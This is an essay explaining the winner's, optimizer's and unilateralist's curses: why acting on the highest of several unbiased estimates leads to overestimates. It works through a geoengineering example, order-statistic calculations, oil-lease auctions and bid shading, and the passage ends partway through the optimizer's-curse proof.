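# The winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse: how the most optimistic of many honest estimates decides

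## Unbiased estimates and what selection does to them

The winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse are names from three fields for what goes wrong when people act on the highest of several honest but imperfect estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the most recent, the unilateralist's curse, with a hypothetical case. Each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations can lower the Earth's average temperature on its own by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight back into space. Each nation considers separately whether to do it. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost one degree.

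The cooling can happen even if no nation is reckless or selfish. Bostrom and colleagues assume that all twenty nations care only about the common good, and that the cooling has the same value whichever nation brings it about. (The case deliberately leaves out the conflicting interests real nations would have, since a cooler climate suits some better than others.) The nations disagree because the question is hard and each has answered it with some error. The case also leaves open whether the cooling was a mistake. Nineteen refusals are some evidence that it was, but the problem is that the arrangement lets the nation that thinks best of the plan determine the planet's temperature, whatever the other nineteen conclude.

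Armstrong (2016) takes the same case further in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, arguing that spraying sulphates is so cheap that most cities could probably afford it. With that many possible actors, one of them would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought the idea was terrible. He doesn't expect this to happen in practice, because governments are used to negotiating over such things and would share information and estimates as they did so.

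### True values and errors

The *true value* of the cooling, V\*, is what it is really worth to the world, and it is negative if the project does net harm. None of the twenty nations knows V\*. Each has an *estimate*, which equals V\* plus an *error* that is positive if its assessors overrate the project and negative if they underrate it. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the assessment with fresh data. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong on any single attempt.

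The typical size of the error is the *standard deviation* (sd). If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two in three are smaller than one sd and about one in twenty is larger than two. The sd is also the natural unit for V\*, because the chance of mistaking a loss for a gain depends on how large the loss is compared with the errors. Assessors who are typically off by 10 billion dollars will mistake a loss of 10 billion for a gain about one time in six, while those typically off by 1 billion will practically never do so.

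Errors are *independent* if knowing one nation's error doesn't help predict another's, which may be nearly true of twenty teams with separate data and methods. *Correlated* errors tend to occur together. If all twenty teams rely on the same climate model, and the model understates the damage to monsoon rainfall, all twenty overrate the project. Correlation reduces the spread among the estimates, so the most optimistic one is closer to the rest and selecting it adds less error. If all twenty estimates were identical, selecting the highest would add none. But the shared part of the error is in every estimate, and neither averaging nor voting removes it.

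Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that assessors' errors are independent. Real assessors read the same journals and often run the same software, so twenty nations probably provide rather fewer than twenty independent opinions, and any result that depends on the number of actors will be somewhat less severe in practice than in the model.

### Five estimates of one project

A small made-up example is enough to show the effect. Suppose the cooling would do net harm worth 10 billion dollars, so that V\* = −10, and only five nations are able to carry it out. Their estimates, in billions, are these:

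| Nation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | +5 | −6 | −7 | −19 | −23 |
| Error | +15 | +4 | +3 | −9 | −13 |

The errors add up to zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The average of the five estimates is the true value, −10. If the five nations voted, the project would lose four to one. If each could act alone on the same estimates, nation A would go ahead because its estimate is 15 too high, and the other four estimates would not affect the outcome.

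The five errors in this example were chosen to cancel neatly, which real errors would hardly ever do, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If the nations make new estimates over many rounds, each with fresh data, the highest of the five is at least as high as their average in every round, and usually well above it. Each nation's estimate is right on average over many rounds, so the average of the five is too. The highest estimate must therefore be too high on average. This holds for any distribution of errors, even if the errors are correlated, as long as the five estimates are not always identical.

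In a single round, the highest estimate can be too low. If errors are independent and each is as likely to be negative as positive, all five estimates fall below V\* in one round out of thirty-two. In the other thirty-one, the highest estimate is too high, by an amount that depends on the standard deviation and the number of estimates.

If the nations' errors are independent, adding more nations tends to bring the average estimate closer to V\* and push the highest further above it. How well the same twenty assessments guide the group therefore depends on whether it acts on their average or on the highest. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind much of the faith in large groups. They state the theorem for average estimates, though strictly it concerns majority votes among people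 who are each more likely to be right than wrong. The contrast holds for either version.

Nation A's assessors are no worse than anyone else's, and they may well give the lowest of the five estimates on the next project. Their errors average zero over all the projects they assess, but well above zero over the projects where their estimate was the highest of the five. This shift is the *selection effect*. It is hard for A to detect because an audit of its assessors' whole record can find no bias even if A is too hopeful on average about the projects it carries out.

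A has another reason for caution, which would apply even if it were the only nation able to act. A *prior* is what someone believes about V\* before seeing the estimate at hand, usually from experience with similar cases. Suppose that nine in ten schemes of this kind have a true value of −10 and one in ten has a true value of +10, and that A's assessors are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and an sd of 10. If they report +5, the chance that the scheme is harmful is still about 77 percent. This is consistent with unbiasedness, which means that the estimates produced by a given true value average out to that value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, use the more careful phrase "conditionally unbiased". The true values behind a given estimate need not average out to that estimate, and when good schemes are rare, most favourable estimates come from bad schemes with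 a lucky error. A has a further reason to doubt its +5 because it was the highest of five estimates.

### The same effect in three settings

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, the term first appeared in their article. When several oil companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, which makes this a *common value* auction. But nobody knows how much oil there is, so each company relies on its own experts. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, but is not certain to, because companies may bid well below their experts' estimates and by different margins.

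Randall (1990), in *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, quotes the engineers' central conclusion, which also describes nation A's predicament. A company without competitors could offset the tracts it had overvalued against those it had undervalued and do well on average, but competitors win most of the tracts it has undervalued, leaving it with what the engineers called "a biased set". *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) models their hypothesis formally, supports it and extends it well beyond oil leases.

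Thaler distinguishes two meanings of the winner's curse. In one, the winner loses money by paying more than the tract is worth. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the experts estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit, because a cautious bid can offset some or all of the overestimate.

In decision analysis, a single analyst with no competitors estimates the value of several options, such as investment projects or research programmes, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, an effect that Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their illustration, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. No choice among them can be a mistake, but an analyst who picks the one with the highest estimate will expect a gain and on average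 be disappointed. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, where he says that the optimizer may well be deciding correctly but that the valuation that comes with the decision is too optimistic. He and two co-authors had published an analysis of a closely related problem in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. Forerunners listed in the references of Smith and Winkler's paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, include the 1971 oil article and a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects.

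The unilateralist's curse is the most recent of the three. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas described it in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, using the same example of twenty nations, and the journal article followed in January 2016. Several actors estimate the value of one action, as bidders estimate the value of one tract, but each actor asks only whether the action is worth more than zero.

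| | Winner's curse | Optimizer's curse | Unilateralist's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | Several bidders | One analyst | Several actors, each able to act alone |
| What they estimate | One object, worth the same to all of them | Several options, each with its own true value | One action, worth the same whoever takes it |
| What the highest estimate decides | Who gets the object and, through the bids, often the price | Which option goes ahead | Whether the action happens at all: it does if the highest estimate is above zero |
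| Who bears the loss | The winning bidder (the seller gains what the winner overpays) | Whoever relied on the estimate, often only as disappointment | Everyone whom the action affects, including the actors who declined |

Bostrom and colleagues say that the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same basic structure and differ in the agents' goals and the nature of the decision. That seems right about the statistics, but the two also differ in when an overestimate matters. In an auction somebody nearly always wins, so the highest estimate nearly always has consequences. In the unilateral case an actor acts only if its estimate is above zero, so the highest estimate can be far too high and have no effect. If V\* is −10 and the most optimistic nation estimates −3, it has overestimated by 7 but still doesn't act. If V\* is positive, an overestimate is harmless because the action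 ought to happen anyway, and having several possible actors makes it more likely that one of them will take it. Overestimates do damage only when the action is harmful, but not so obviously harmful that every actor notices.

The last row of the table shows an important difference. A bidder who falls for the winner's curse bears the loss, which gives bidders a motive to learn and drives out some of those who don't. But the nation that cools the planet by mistake shares the damage with nineteen others that judged correctly and couldn't stop it.

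The same effects occur in reverse when the lowest estimate decides. When a contract goes to the builder who offers the lowest price, the winner tends to be the one who most underestimated the costs. When a project needs everybody's consent, the least favourable estimate decides, and worthwhile projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues count this "spoiling" as part of the unilateralist's curse, since it is formally the same problem with the sign reversed. Their examples include the veto of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, though they grant that some vetoes reflect national interests. If a treaty let the twenty nations cool the planet only by unanimous agreement, one nation with an unusually pessimistic estimate could block a project that the other nineteen had correctly judged worthwhile.

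## How far the highest of many estimates overshoots

The highest estimate exceeds V\* by the highest error, so its average overshoot is the average of the highest error, whatever V\* is.

### The distribution of the highest error

Let Fᵢ(x) be the chance that nation i's error is at most x. The highest of N errors is at most x exactly when every error is at most x. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is the product F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … × F_N(x), as Ben-Haim shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). If the errors also have the same distribution F, the product is F(x)ᴺ.

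In the made-up example, nation A overrated the project by 15 billion dollars. If the five nations' errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 billion, each nation's error stays below 15 billion with probability 0.933, so all five stay below it with probability 0.933⁵, or about 0.71. Any one nation therefore overshoots by 15 billion or more in 7 percent of rounds, but the highest of the five errors is that large in 29 percent. The median of the highest error is about 11.3 billion, because a single error stays below that amount with probability 0.871, and 0.871⁵ is about one half.

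Differentiating F(x)ᴺ gives the probability density of the highest error, N × F(x)ᴺ⁻¹ × f(x), where f(x) is the density of a single error. The factor N appears because any of the N nations can have the highest error, and F(x)ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability that the other N − 1 errors are all smaller. Selecting the highest error therefore multiplies the density of a single error at x by N × F(x)ᴺ⁻¹. For five nations, this factor is below 1 for errors under about +4.4 billion and above 1 for larger ones, and it approaches 5 for the largest. This makes low errors rarer and high errors more common, which raises the average.

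### The average overshoot for normal errors

The average of the highest error is the integral of x times its density. For two normal errors the calculation is simpler, because the higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Unbiased errors average zero in the long run, and the gap between two independent normal errors averages 1.13 sd, so the higher one overshoots by 0.56 sd on average. For larger N the integral generally needs a computer. Harter (1961) is the standard table, and Royston (1982) reports that its values are accurate to five decimal places for selected N up to 400. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists every value up to N = 200. For larger groups, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula (0.2069 ln ln N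 + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.24 sd for a thousand estimates.

| Number of independent estimates (N) | Average overshoot of the highest, in sd | √(2 ln N), a common approximation | Approximation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 31% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

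The overshoot in dollars is the overshoot in standard deviations multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors. If that standard deviation is $10 billion, the highest of five estimates is on average $11.6 billion too high, and the highest of twenty is $18.7 billion too high. If the cooling is really worth −$10 billion, the most optimistic of five nations will on average estimate it at +$1.6 billion, and the most optimistic of twenty at +$8.7 billion.

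These are averages, and the overshoot varies from round to round. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' approximation, the standard deviation of the highest error is 0.67 times that of a single error with five estimates and 0.35 times with a thousand. The highest of a thousand estimates overshoots by more on average than the highest of five, but by a more predictable amount.

Statisticians call the highest, second highest and so on of a set of random draws its *order statistics*. The second highest estimate also tends to be too high. It overshoots by 0.50 sd on average among five estimates and by 1.41 sd among twenty, which is more than the highest of five does. A large group will therefore usually include more than one very optimistic nation.

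### Why the growth is slow

Going from two estimates to four adds 0.47 sd to the average overshoot, while going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.24. The chance that a normal error exceeds x sd shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so each further increase in the overshoot takes many more estimates than the last. The highest of N errors tends to be near the level that a single error exceeds about one time in N. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N and solving for x gives √(2 ln N), the approximation in the table.

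The formula √(2 ln N) is a poor approximation to the average highest error for any group of realistic size. For two estimates it gives more than twice the right answer. The inaccuracy comes from treating e^(−x²/2) as the chance that a single error exceeds x standard deviations (sd). At three sd, e^(−x²/2) is about 0.011, while the actual chance is 0.00135, about eight times smaller. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*, find that even for a million draws the formula gives 5.26 where the exact value is 4.86. The gap falls only from 0.61 sd at N = 2 to 0.40 sd at a million. They urge people to stop using the approximation unless N is "fantastically large". They suggest instead using the value that a single error exceeds with probability 0.5615/N. For fifty draws this gives 2.28, compared with an exact value of 2.25 and 2.80 from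 the square-root formula. The old formula is still useful as an upper limit on the true average, and it also grows slowly with N, as the true average does.

The accuracy of the estimates therefore usually matters more than their number. Halving every nation's error halves the overshoot. To get the same reduction by excluding nations, a group of twenty would have to shrink to between three and four, and a group of a thousand to about twelve. This comparison assumes normally distributed errors; with heavier tails, extra estimates increase the overshoot much more.

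### Errors that the estimators share

The table assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that every pair of nations has the same positive correlation r between their errors. Lopes (2018), in *On the Maximum of Dependent Gaussian Random Variables*, writes each error (in sd) as the sum of two parts:

error of nation i = √r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ

Z₀ is a random draw shared by all the nations, such as the error in a climate model they all use, and Zᵢ is nation i's private draw. All the draws are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since Z₀ is the same for every nation, it doesn't affect which nation's estimate is highest. The highest error is therefore √r times Z₀ plus √(1 − r) times the highest private draw. Z₀ averages zero over many projects, so the average overshoot is the value in the table times √(1 − r).

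For twenty nations, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the average overshoot only from 1.87 to 1.62 sd. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.32 sd, about what six or seven independent nations would produce, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 0.84 sd, about what three would produce. Moderate correlation helps less than one might expect because the overshoot is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation.

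Real correlations are rarely all equal, but the formula still gives a minimum. Lopes relies on a 1962 lemma of Slepian's, which implies that if no pair of errors has a correlation above r, the average overshoot is at least as large as it would be if every pair had correlation r. A few independent estimators also guarantee a minimum. If five of the twenty nations have their own models and data, the highest estimate overshoots by at least 1.16 sd on average, even if the other fifteen all copy one another.

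Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with a simpler case, which Ben-Haim reproduces. Two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is too high, so the higher estimate overshoots by half the fixed amount on average. With perfect positive correlation, the chance is 50 percent and the average overshoot is zero. Negative correlation increases the overshoot. In the extreme case, one estimate is always too high, and that estimate is selected.

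Averaging doesn't remove the shared error, which can be large. Suppose that each nation's error still has an sd of 10 billion and the correlation is 0.5. The shared and private parts of the error then each have an sd of 7.1 billion. Averaging twenty estimates nearly removes the private part, but the average is still typically off by 7.2 billion, compared with 2.2 billion if the errors were independent. Averaging a million estimates would only reduce the 7.2 to 7.1. The highest estimate also contains the full shared error. If the common climate model makes every estimate 7 billion too high, the highest of the twenty will be about 20 billion too high on average. If the model makes every estimate 7 billion too low, the highest will still be about 6 billion too high on average.

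The nations cannot detect the shared error by comparing their estimates, however many they collect, because it shifts every estimate by the same amount. It also makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. Cook notes in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) that the average gap between the highest and lowest of N normal draws is twice the average distance of the highest from the mean, so for twenty independent estimates the gap averages 3.73 sd. An observer can use this to estimate the sd from the gap. If the nations' errors have an sd of 10 billion, the gap averages 37 billion when the errors are independent and 26 billion when their correlation is 0.5. An observer who wrongly assumes independence in the second case will conclude that the nations are typically off by only 7 billion.

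### Estimators who differ in accuracy

So far we have assumed that every nation estimates equally accurately. If some are less accurate than others, the product F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … still gives the distribution of the highest error, but its factors differ.

With two estimators, each nation has the higher estimate half the time, even if one is less accurate, because the difference between two independent, unbiased normal errors is as likely to be positive as negative. In larger groups, the less accurate estimators have the highest estimate more often than their share of the group would suggest. Suppose that sixteen of the twenty nations are careful, with an sd of 5 billion, and four are rough, with an sd of 15 billion, and that all the errors are unbiased and independent. The chance that the highest error is no larger than x is F_careful(x)¹⁶ × F_rough(x)⁴. Numerical integration shows that one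 of the four rough nations has the highest estimate about 72 percent of the time, although they make up only 20 percent of the group.

The overshoot also grows. If all twenty nations made careful estimates, the highest would be 9.3 billion too high on average. With four nations making rough estimates, it is about 17 billion too high. The typical error of the average of all twenty estimates rises far less, from 1.1 to 1.8 billion.

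The imbalance grows with the size of the error. A rough nation overrates the project by more than 10 billion about eleven times as often as a careful one does, and by more than 15 billion well over a hundred times as often. More generally, Gwern notes that when two populations differ even slightly in mean or standard deviation, one of them makes up more and more of the cases above a threshold as the threshold rises. A very high estimate is therefore some evidence that the estimator is rough, as well as evidence about the project.

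A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box estimates its contents, with an error equal to the difference between two dice rolls. One box is labelled 50, and its dice have one side each, so the label is exactly right. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their dice have twenty sides, and their labels run from 36 to 60. Five of those labels are above 50, and someone who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

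### Average overshoot and the chance of crossing a line

The average overshoot is easy to confuse with the chance that at least one estimate crosses some fixed line. That chance is 1 − F(x)ᴺ for independent errors, where x is the distance from the true value to the line. It behaves quite differently as the group grows. Take a line 2 sd above the true value, which a single estimate crosses 2.3 percent of the time:

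| Number of independent estimates | Average overshoot, in sd | Chance that at least one is more than 2 sd too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 37% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | nearly 100% |

The chance that the highest estimate crosses the line grows almost in proportion to the number of estimates while it is small, then levels off as it approaches certainty. The average overshoot has no upper limit, but its growth slows. Going from five estimates to a hundred roughly doubles the average overshoot and multiplies the chance of crossing the line by eight. Going from a hundred to a thousand adds 0.73 sd to the average overshoot, but at most ten percentage points to the chance.

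You also can't judge how likely a crossing is from the average overshoot alone. The highest of twenty estimates overshoots by 1.87 sd on average, which is short of the line, but at least one of the twenty crosses it in more than a third of rounds.

Which quantity matters depends on the decision. A company that bids in proportion to its estimate loses more the higher that estimate is, so it needs to know the size of the overshoot. A nation deciding whether to cool the planet acts if it estimates that the net benefit is above zero, and an estimate just above zero has the same consequences as one far above it.

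When errors are correlated, it is risky to infer the chance of a large overshoot from the average overshoot. The highest estimate from twenty nations whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 overshoots by an average of 0.84 sd, nearly the same as the 0.85 sd for three independent nations. But the chance that at least one of the twenty is more than 2 sd too high is about 10 percent, compared with 7 percent for the three, because the shared error occasionally raises all twenty estimates at once. Nearly five independent nations would be needed to produce a 10 percent chance. No single "effective number" of independent estimators can therefore represent a correlated group, and a number that gives the right average overshoot will understate the chance of a large one.

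## The winner's curse in auctions

### Private and common values

Economists traditionally divide auctions into private-value and common-value auctions, and the winner's curse arises only in common-value auctions. The standard example of a common-value auction is the bidding for oil tracts. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them and is uncertain only about the other bidders. Kagel and Levin (2001) draw this distinction in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of laboratory auctions.

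A rival's low bid is evidence against the winner's estimate only if the two bidders were estimating something in common. Suppose a collector would pay $5,000 for the pleasure of having a painting on her wall, and she wins it when everyone else stops at $3,000. The others evidently like the painting less than she does, but that doesn't affect how much she will enjoy it. An oil company that wins a tract when its rivals stop at $3 million has more reason to worry, because their geologists were estimating the same oil and probably expected to find less of it.

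Most real auctions mix private and common values. The collector may want to resell the painting one day, in which case other people's opinion of it matters to her too. An oil company with better drilling technology can get more out of the same tract than its rivals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) nevertheless considers the common-value model a much better approximation than the private-value model for mineral rights and financial assets.

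### The oil engineers' rule

Capen, Clapp and Campbell arrived at the idea because their employer had won too many leases. In the early 1960s, according to AAPG Explorer, Atlantic Refining (later Atlantic Richfield) bought almost everything it bid on at a sale of leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for a remedy. Campbell started from an existing theory of bidding, which turned out to contain an error, and cut the bids by about 30 percent. But the geologists had also lowered their estimates of the chance of success, and the geophysicists had shrunk their targets, and none of the groups knew what the others were doing. The bids ended up so low that the company bought nothing.

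Campbell and Clapp then corrected the error and simulated the bidding on a computer with 20,000 random trials. Capen took over Campbell's work in 1965, and the company began using the new strategy in 1967. The rule was to estimate a lease's value from its geology and then bid about 30 percent of that value, depending on the competition and on how uncertain the estimate was. Bidding such a small fraction makes sense if estimates are often wrong by a large factor, because a company that bids a third of its estimate still roughly breaks even when the estimate is three times too high.

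Many managers disliked the rule because it lowered their chance of winning. Capen recalled that a lease's results often took five to ten years to come in, by which time the company had promoted or transferred the people who had overpaid for it.

### Four bidders for one tract

A simple model that Kagel and Levin use in their experiments shows how large the correction should be. Each of N bidders receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance e of the true value V\*. The bidders know e and N, and they know that every true value within a wide range was equally likely beforehand, so a bidder has no reason to expect its estimate to be too high until it considers the competition.

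Suppose that e is $10 million and that the tract is really worth $100 million, so that all estimates lie between $90 million and $110 million. N random points divide an interval into N + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The interval here is 2e long, so each gap averages 2e/(N + 1), and the highest estimate is on average one gap below the top:

average highest estimate = V\* + e − 2e/(N + 1) = V\* + e(N − 1)/(N + 1)

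With four bidders, the estimates ranked from lowest to highest average $94 million, $98 million, $102 million and $106 million. The highest is too high by an average of 0.6e, or $6 million. With seven bidders, it is too high by an average of 0.75e, or $7.5 million.

In a *first-price sealed-bid* auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. If all four companies bid their own estimates, the winner pays $106 million on average for a tract worth $100 million, losing $6 million.

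A more careful bidder *conditions on winning* by working out what the tract would be worth if its own estimate were the highest of the four. For an estimate of x, that value is x − e(N − 1)/(N + 1), or x minus $6 million. The bidder doesn't have to believe that its estimate is the highest, and the chance of that is only one in four. But if the highest estimate wins, the bid has no consequences in the other three cases, so the bidder should choose its bid for the case in which it wins. EconPort, an online economics handbook, therefore advises bidders to assume that any estimate they have is the highest.

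A company that bids x minus $6 million will break even on average, which is hardly worth the trouble of bidding. It can do better by bidding a little less. This will lose it some auctions, but it was making nothing on those anyway, and it will make a profit on the ones it still wins. Bidding below one's estimate, for either reason, is called *bid shading*. The bidders stop shading when the profit they would lose by winning less often outweighs the gain from paying less. Kagel and Levin give the resulting bid for bidders who care only about average profit:

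bid = x − e + h(x), where h(x) = 2e/(N + 1) × exp(−N(x − L − e)/(2e))

L is the lowest value the tract could have had. The term h(x) matters only for estimates near L. With four bidders, it is $4 million when x is $10 million above L and about half a million when x is $20 million above it. For most estimates, the bid is therefore very close to x − e. On average, the winner pays about $96 million and makes a profit of $4 million.

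In this model, x − e is also the lowest value the tract could have given the bidder's estimate, because the errors have a strict upper limit. A company that bids x − e can therefore never lose money. If the errors were normally distributed, no bid of any useful size would be completely safe.

### Careful bidders among naive ones

A company that understands all this may not gain much from it if its rivals don't. Suppose three of the four companies bid their own estimates. The fourth still does best to bid x − e, but it now wins only one auction in 64, instead of one in four, and makes $2 million on average when it wins. Kagel and Levin point out that if everyone else bids above the break-even level, doing the same loses money on average.

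The careful company would be much better off if its rivals were careful too. Atlantic Richfield's researchers noticed this and wanted to publish their strategy, but its lawyers and some of its managers were reluctant to give it away. The head of research called the plan to publish "legalized collusion". Some economists doubted that oil companies could keep making such an expensive mistake, and similarly suspected that talk of a winner's curse might be a way of getting rivals to lower their bids.

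A company that is the only naive bidder mostly hurts itself. If it bids its own estimate while the other three bid x − e, it wins about 73 percent of the auctions and loses an average of $2.3 million on each one it wins. The average loss is $6 million when all four are naive. The lone naive bidder loses less per win because, when a company wins most auctions, winning is weaker evidence that it overestimated.

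### More rivals

Adding bidders has two opposite effects on what a company should bid. Having the highest of seven estimates is stronger evidence of an overestimate than having the highest of four, so the company should value the tract less if it wins. But it also has more competitors to beat, so it can't afford to leave itself as much profit. In the example, with e at $10 million, the two parts of the discount are as follows:

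| Number of bidders | Discount needed to break even ($ million) | Further discount for profit ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

Apart from the small term h, the two effects cancel exactly in this model, so a company should bid the same against nineteen rivals as against one. With other distributions of errors, the best bid can rise or fall as bidders join.

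In a private-value auction, only the competitive effect applies. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be any amount between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid is 75 percent of the bidder's value with four bidders and 86 percent with seven. People who are used to such auctions may learn to bid more when there are more bidders. This habit is dangerous in a common-value auction, because the break-even discount increases with every extra bidder. If seven companies bid only $6 million below their estimates, which would be enough for the winner to break even with four companies, the winner loses $1.5 million on average.

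### Equilibrium bidding

The bid of about x − e is a *Nash equilibrium*: if everyone else bids this way, no bidder can gain by bidding differently. *A Model of Rational Competitive Bidding*, published in 1969, derived equilibrium strategies and profits for bidders who are uncertain about an object's value, as a function of their number and accuracy. Kagel and Levin credit Robert Wilson's 1977 paper with the first equilibrium solution for first-price common-value auctions.

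In equilibrium the winner does not lose money on average. A company can guarantee a profit of zero by not bidding, so a strategy that loses money on average cannot be part of an equilibrium. This argument assumes that bidders understand their situation well enough to notice when they would do better not to bid, and laboratory experiments give plenty of reason to doubt that beginners do.

As the number of bidders in the example grows, the highest estimate moves away from the true value, toward $110 million, while the equilibrium price moves closer to the true value. The winning bid is about $10 million below the highest estimate, so it averages $96 million with four bidders, $97.5 million with seven and $99 million with twenty. With a great many bidders, the price would be almost exactly right even though none of them knew the value. Letting the highest estimate decide is therefore not harmful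 in itself, as long as everyone corrects for it.

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, extended the analysis to objects whose worth depends partly on the bidder's own tastes and partly on qualities that matter to everyone. Their model also allows bidders' estimates to be related in more general ways than Wilson's does. They found that the auction's form affects how much sellers receive, because some forms give bidders more information, which lets them bid less cautiously.

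The four bidders for the oil tract illustrate this. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each company does best to bid what the tract would be worth if its estimate were tied for the highest, which is x minus $5 million. The second-highest estimate averages $102 million, so the price averages $97 million, $1 million more than in the first-price auction. In an *English* auction, the auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder is left. The last two companies can work out the other two companies' estimates from the prices at which those companies dropped out, and the final price averages $98 million. Milgrom and Weber prove that the three forms rank in this order by average price under fairly general conditions, if bidders care only about average profit.

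They also show that a seller can expect a higher price if it has a policy of publishing expert appraisals. Kagel (2003), in a later version of the survey with Levin, explains why. Every bidder has lowered its bid on the assumption that its estimate is the highest. All but one are wrong about this and have been too pessimistic about the tract, so an unbiased appraisal is on average good news to them. They raise their bids, and the company with the highest estimate has to raise its own in response.

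### Two senses of the term

Kagel and Levin complain that many economists, especially theorists, use "winner's curse" in a milder sense, for the difference between the winner's own estimate and what the object is worth on average given that it won. In the example with four bidders this difference is $6 million, whether the companies bid naively or carefully, as long as the highest estimate wins. Kagel and Levin reserve the term for bidders who fail to allow for the difference: "you win, you lose money, and you curse". Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, likewise apply it to bids so high that winning is unprofitable. Used this way, the term describes a mistake that a bidder can avoid. A company that bids according to the equilibrium expects that, if it wins, the tract will turn out to be worth less than its geologists estimated, so it isn't disappointed when this happens.

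A bidder who ignores what winning implies about the other bids can lose money, but can also come out ahead. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) describes a second-price auction in which Alice and Bob bid for the combined contents of their two wallets. Each knows only what is in their own wallet, and any amount from $0 to $100 is equally likely. Alice has $30, so she naively adds the $50 that Bob has on average and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30. He then has $15 on average, so she pays an average of $65 for $45 and loses $20. If she had $80 instead, she would gain an average of $30 when she won, despite making the same mistake.

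She should instead have bid $60, twice what she has, which is what the wallets would contain if she and Bob were tied. If Bob also bids twice what he has, she still wins whenever he has less than $30, but now pays an average of $30 for wallets containing an average of $45. Bidders can also correct this mistake only partly. In a model by Eyster and Rabin, on which Chen and colleagues build, a number between zero and one measures how far bidders neglect the link between a rival's bid and what the rival knows. At one half, Alice would bid $70.

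With $70 in her wallet, Alice would have made an average profit of $20 even with the naive strategy, paying $85 for $105. If both players had bid carefully, she would have made $35. Over all possible wallets, naive winners overestimate the contents by about $17 on average and still gain about $17, half of what careful winners gain. Bidders who lose money on average have therefore not allowed enough for being selected, but this can also be true of bidders who make money.

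## The optimizer's curse in decision analysis

An analyst who compares several options has no rivals but still acts on the highest of several estimates. Smith and Winkler proved that if each option's estimate is unbiased given its true value, the estimate of the chosen option exceeds that option's true value on average, unless the best option always has the highest estimate. They call this average excess the *expected disappointment*.

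Harrison and March described "postdecision surprises" in organisations in 1984, and Smith and Winkler later used the phrase in their subtitle. Smith and Winkler suspect that the optimizer's curse helps explain why executives become sceptical of decision analysis after seeing many projects fall short of their forecasts.

### The proof

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an online essay, gives a short version of the proof. Take the true values as fixed. Let b be the option that is really best and c the option with the highest estimate, which may or may not be the same one. Then

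estimate(c) − V\*(c) ≥ estimate(b) − V\*(c) ≥ estimate(b) − V\*(b)

The first step holds because no option has a higher estimate than c, and the second because no option has a higher true value than b. The left-hand side is the disappointment, and the right-hand side is the error in the estimate of b. That error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and b, unlike c, doesn't depend on them. The disappointment therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if some other option ever gets a higher estimate than b.

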